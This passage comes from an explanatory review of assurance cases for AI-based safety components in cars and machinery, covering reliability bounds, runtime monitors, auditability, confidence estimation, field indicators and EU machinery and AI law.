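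The paper demonstrates the tool without evaluating it. It reports no trial with users, and its sample conclusion has blanks where the numbers of suspected and confirmed label errors would go. The example also ends once the labels are corrected. The 2022 formula requires an estimate of how many wrong labels remain after that, but Jöckel and colleagues leave the estimate to a later step, which they don't demonstrate.

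### How well the bound holds up

p_oos is the hardest value to defend because it rests partly on expert judgement. The example requires 99.99% confidence in the test result, yet a quarter of the target is taken up by an estimate that no test can confirm. If p_oos were really 0.002 and the car had no GPS check, it would use up the entire target, and even a model that never missed a sign in Germany would fail to meet it. Kläs and colleagues ask for estimates that are pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level, but a reviewer has no way to calculate whether they are.

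The overall confidence is also lower than 0.9999. The test result and the monitor's detection rate each have up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the wrong side of their limits, so the chance of at least one error can be as high as 2 in 10,000. Developers can fix this by calculating each limit at a higher confidence level.

The detection term also contains a small mistake. The formula deducts p_detect as if the monitor's measured performance applied to all images, but it applies only to those inside the scope. In the example, this makes the bound about 3 in 10 million too low, which hardly matters against a target of 0.002. The paper also gives a wrong simplification of the scope step, but the example doesn't use it.

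Correlated images are a more serious problem. The limit of 149 misses assumes 100,000 independent images. Suppose the developers have ten images of each of 10,000 signs, and the model always recognises a sign in all ten or in none. They have only 10,000 independent cases and can accept no more than five missed signs, or 50 missed images. Kläs and colleagues mention correlation as a threat to the test data but don't include it in the formula.

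The monitor is difficult to measure because developers can test it only on cases where the model fails. The example uses 200 misses, although a model with that many would not pass even at the most generous limit of 0.0025, which allows about 190. A better model would leave fewer failures to test the monitor on. If it missed only 40 signs and the monitor caught 17 of them, again 42.5%, the developers could be confident of a detection rate of only about 17% instead of 30%. Such a model would meet the target here without a monitor, but with a stricter target the developers might need the monitor and be unable to show that it works.

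The formula doesn't account for false alarms. A monitor that flagged nearly every image would catch nearly every miss and get almost full credit, but the car would keep slowing down unnecessarily, which is a nuisance and can cause accidents. Given what Schneider and colleagues report about wrappers triggering too often, developers would need a separate limit on false alarms.

Schneider and colleagues also hold that developers have no way to get strong evidence that a learned component will always work as intended, and should therefore make other, redundant channels responsible for safety. Their view doesn't contradict the formula, because claiming a failure rate of 0.002 is much weaker than claiming that the component always works. But the formula becomes hard to use when safety depends on the learned component alone. If the component had to meet a target of 10⁻⁴, the highest failure probability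 that SIL 4 allows, the example's allowance for use outside the scope would be two and a half times the target, even with the GPS check.

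## Whether assurance cases can be audited and used under European law

Before an assurance case can replace a checklist, somebody outside the company has to be able to judge it. In Europe this is often a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. Its auditors would have to decide, for example, whether to accept the argument for the stop-sign component, including the expert estimate of how often the car leaves its target application scope. The developers would like to know in advance what the auditors will accept.

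### What checklists do better

A checklist suits both auditors and manufacturers. An auditor checking whether the developers inspected the code gets a yes or a no, and a second auditor will nearly always get the same answer. The manufacturer knows from the start what it will have to show. Adler and Klaes concede that a checklist can be faster and cheaper because it requires less reasoning. It also requires less expertise. An auditor of an assurance case for a learned component must understand both safety engineering and data science, and very few people know both well.

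Checklists are also less exposed to commercial bias, an advantage Adler and Klaes don't discuss. The company that writes an assurance case wants to sell the machine, so it has a motive to find its own argument convincing. A committee has less reason to favor a particular company, because it writes the checklist before anyone knows whose products it will delay.

But auditors can agree with each other and still be wrong if the standard they follow has gaps. Adler and Klaes give the example of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which doesn't deal sufficiently with functions that need a good grasp of the traffic around the car. The industry therefore developed another standard, ISO/PAS 21448, for cases where a system works as designed but perceives too little. That standard came with a warning that higher levels of automation might need further measures. Adler and Klaes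 see such gaps as another reason to write the argument down. They would keep the results of the standard's requirements as evidence inside the assurance case, so auditors could still use a checklist for the parts that experience has settled. But the example also shows that a committee can close a gap with another standard once engineers know about it.

A more practical problem is that nobody can yet write a good checklist for machine learning. Beining (2021), in *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen*, points out that the established standards are based on years of experience with machines. There is little such experience with AI, because companies won't use it widely in safety functions until there is an accepted way to show that it is safe. Beining sees assurance cases as a temporary measure until standards catch up. This is a weaker claim than Adler's, since a temporary measure might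 become unnecessary after ten years of field data, whereas Adler doubts that SIL tables can be made to fit neural networks at all.

### The ExamAI workshop

Beining's paper came out of ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI. Adler and Klaes presented their proposal at an ExamAI workshop to participants from industry, the statutory accident insurers, commissions for occupational safety and standardisation, and national, European and international working groups on safety and AI.

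The discussion raised the problem of objectivity, since ideally every auditor would reach the same verdict on the same case. Adler and Klaes mention a safety case framework from Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving vehicles, which sets out how to assess a case but not when to accept it. They were looking into whether their two top claims could serve as general acceptance criteria. The quantitative target seems suited to this, because an auditor can compare a number with a limit. The ALARP claim is harder to use this way, because two auditors may disagree about whether another month of work would have been reasonable.

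Industry also raised the conflict over trade secrets. Another problem was the shortage of skilled people, which affects companies as much as auditors. Beining adds that suppliers, manufacturers and operators would have to cooperate closely, and that writing the assurance case adds considerable work to development.

The project made three recommendations to politicians:

- **Create places to experiment.** The car industry has test areas and pilot projects with autonomous shuttle buses, but manufacturing has few equivalents. Adler and Klaes want financial support for this work, because some of the organisations whose help it needs will not profit from the machines.
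- **Support standardisation.** Agreeing on rules for writing and auditing assurance cases takes a lot of time. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, and universities with useful knowledge often gain little by taking part.
- **Change the culture in both fields.** Safety engineers would have to move away from checklists, and AI developers would have to become more rigorous and document that rigour in an assurance case.

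These measures would help most with skills and experience. They would do little about trade secrets, and they would make auditors' judgments more consistent only if somebody turned the experience into guidance.

### Measuring the strength of an argument

Auditors might agree more often if they could calculate how strong an argument is. In September 2023, Adler ended a talk to a workshop of 39 safety specialists in Southampton by raising argument strength and sufficient safety as issues that were still open, according to the summary by Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023) in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*.

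Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an assurance case. Graydon and Holloway examined them in 2017, and Adler and Klaes quote their conclusion that there is "no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" when deciding whether to put a critical system into use.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried two such methods on a very different kind of product. Their safety case argues that a general-purpose AI model isn't capable enough to add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They took a fragment with seven components, all of which have to hold for the conclusion to follow. One method multiplies the confidence in each component, and the other adds up the doubts. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component:

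0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95 and 1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95

The requirement gets stricter as the number of components grows. With 50 components at 99.3% each, overall confidence is only about 70%, and reaching 95% would take about 99.9% in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that people can reach such figures when judging uncertain future events. They caution that their result applies to independent claims that must all be true. A case can also support one claim with several separate arguments. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%.

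The same reasoning applies to the stop-sign example, where the developers have 99.99% confidence in the test result. That figure accounts only for random sampling error. If a reviewer is 95% sure that the test images represent real driving, the test can't justify more than about 95% confidence in the failure rate, however many images the developers add.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the confidence in each component. This would make the estimates reproducible, but like a checklist, the panel can give the same wrong answer every time. Their more useful finding is probably that trying to estimate confidence numerically improves the safety case even when the numbers are hard to defend, because it makes people look for weak points. They recommend including challengers from outside the company, which would also help counter a manufacturer's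 bias towards its own argument.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse where the uncertainty in such arguments comes from. They want assurance for autonomous systems to become comparable to that for conventional ones, but claim only that combining new methods "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps. An auditor would still have to decide how much of the remaining uncertainty to accept.

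### Do assurance cases make products safer?

Wolny and colleagues admit that the empirical evidence for safety cases is weak. The admission carries some weight because they took the wording from a 2021 paper by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, and Habli and Hawkins helped develop the York methods. Good experiments are expensive, which explains why the evidence is missing but gives a manufacturer no reason to prefer an assurance case to a checklist.

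A smaller experiment might be affordable. Researchers could plant mistakes in a machine's documentation, give some auditors a checklist and others an assurance case, and measure how many mistakes each group finds and how often the auditors agree. This would test the main advantage Adler claims for assurance cases, though it wouldn't show that they prevent accidents.

At the Southampton workshop, Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF presented interviews with 36 experts from 18 companies that develop safety cases. The pitfalls he reported included documentation, poor communication and the argumentation itself, which is supposed to be the method's strength.

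### Collecting evidence after the sale

Adler and Klaes want developers to keep testing the assurance case's argument once the machine is in use. They adopt safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. An SPI is a measurement taken during operation to check whether a particular claim or assumption in the assurance case is true.

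Some assumptions are easy to check this way. In the stop-sign example, the developers estimate how often the car is used outside its scope, and they could check that estimate by having cars log how often they cross a border. Logging how often cars pass a new kind of sign is harder, because the car would have to detect that the sign is new. Missed detections are harder still, because a robot can't count the people it failed to detect. The developers need a second sensor or someone to review recordings.

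SPIs can also reveal situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose the developers claim that their robot always stays at least a metre away from moving objects, and they measure the distance with a separate sensor. If the robot repeatedly gets too close to bicycles, the measurements will show it even if the developers never thought about bicycles. This works only when the unforeseen situation violates a claim that somebody decided to measure.

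Wolny and colleagues propose using such data to control how quickly a product enters the market. A manufacturer would start with a few machines under human supervision, as robotaxi companies have done. As field data confirm the assumptions, the argument gets stronger and can justify more machines with less supervision.

For example, suppose ten supervised robots each meet 100 people a day. If the supervisors never have to step in for 30 days, the robots have completed 30,000 encounters without a failure. The manufacturer could be 95% confident that the robots fail less than once in 10,000 encounters. This assumes that the encounters are independent and that a supervisor would notice every failure. In practice the robots would mostly meet the same workers in the same hall, so the result would be much weaker evidence about a different factory. A retrained model would also need new data. Wolny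 and colleagues cite several methods for parts of this process and consider it an open question how far these can be combined for autonomous machines.

### A person detector under two laws

AI already monitors the danger zone of some circular saws, but only as an assistance function. Wolny and colleagues consider what would happen if a manufacturer wanted to sell an AI person detector as a safety component, meaning that people's safety would depend on it.

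The EU Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The detector is high-risk if it is a safety component and the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess it.

If the detector continues to learn after the sale, it always needs an outside assessment. If its training has ended, the need for one depends on whether there is a harmonised standard for the product. This is a standard written at the European Commission's request, and a manufacturer who follows it can presume that the product meets the law. With such a standard, the manufacturer may be able to do the assessment itself, in which case the detector isn't high-risk. The detector is high-risk if there is no such standard.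 Two identical detectors could therefore be classified differently if the standard was completed after one was sold and before the other was.

That was the position in 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, keeps this test but changes its consequences. Most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that lawmakers introduced this change at short notice and that it was contentious for a long time.

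EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should not, in principle, have to do two separate assessments. Until the new requirements arrive, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply, and manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. In August 2026, the Machinery Regulation itself had no harmonised standards for AI. Wolny and colleagues' reasoning implies that, without such standards, even a detector that has stopped learning would probably need an outside assessment.

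The amendment also clarifies that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it serves only convenience or efficiency and has no bearing on safety. The gesture-recognition component in the Fraunhofer example would probably count, even though its purpose is to save time, because a false detection can endanger people.

### Why following the rules may not be enough

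Wolny and colleagues have a more basic complaint, which is that neither law explains why a machine that meets its requirements is safe or why the list of requirements should be complete. A manufacturer could have a risk management system, good records and carefully checked data, and still overlook the worker in the winter jacket. The 2026 amendment doesn't resolve this. It requires the Commission to reflect the AI Act's requirements and match its level of protection, so any gap in those requirements is likely to carry over.

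In their KAN article, Adler and Kläs advise lawmakers to regulate the claims near the top of an assurance case and leave the details open. A law might require the manufacturer to show that the detector finds people reliably enough for the intended use, without prescribing how. A detailed rule may cost money without adding anything to the safety argument for a particular product. The Commission has limited room to follow this advice, because the requirements it must carry over include details such as record-keeping. Broader claims would also leave more to each auditor's judgement, which was the objection at the ExamAI workshop.

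Manufacturers can already use an assurance case to show that a product complies with the law, since harmonised standards are voluntary. But an assurance case alone doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that comes with following such a standard. They have to convince the notified body, and can't be sure beforehand that they will.

### Which standards use assurance cases

Some newer standards call for assurance cases, mostly for road vehicles. The table shows the situation as Wolny and colleagues described it in 2025.

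| Document | Field | Role of the assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | Helps assessors check that the case is reasonably complete and well formed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | The key deliverable |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Autonomous systems in all sectors | A core concept |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in all sectors | None |
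| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Follow-up to TR 5469 | None |

For vehicles, developers can use ISO/PAS 8800 to build the AI part of the assurance case, and an assessor can use UL 4600 to examine the whole case. VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule, comes closest to what Adler wants for machinery. Its assurance cases cover safety and other aspects of trustworthiness.

The group that maintains IEC 61508 leads the work on both TR 5469 and TS 22440, which may explain why neither uses assurance cases. Adler and Klaes observed in 2022 that TR 5469 was moving towards a rule-based approach. They suggest that machine builders have had less reason to adopt assurance cases because their products are generally simpler, less dangerous and less in need of AI for safety. This explanation becomes weaker as robots start to steer around people.

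The standards that require an assurance case list topics to cover and mistakes to avoid, but they can't establish whether a particular case is good enough. Wolny and colleagues say that a company can follow all of this guidance and still produce an argument that is too weak or that a notified body rejects.

### A public example

Wolny and colleagues think a worked example would help. In 2021, ExamAI recommended assurance cases for AI in machinery, but four years later Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed published case from that field. They propose a public example, to be discussed by a community open to any person or company.

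Members would raise objections to the argument and collect the replies. They would also name common types of argument so that people could refer to the known objections to each. Safety engineers already do this with "proven in use", the argument that a product is safe because it has worked well for a long time. An obvious objection is that the new conditions of use may be different. Researchers with a new method, such as a test of a model's performance on disturbed images, could show which step of the example the method strengthens.

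Some versions would differ in structure and others in the strength of their arguments. Field data would then gradually strengthen the arguments. When Wolny and colleagues published the plan in 2025, they had not yet chosen a machine and asked readers to suggest one.
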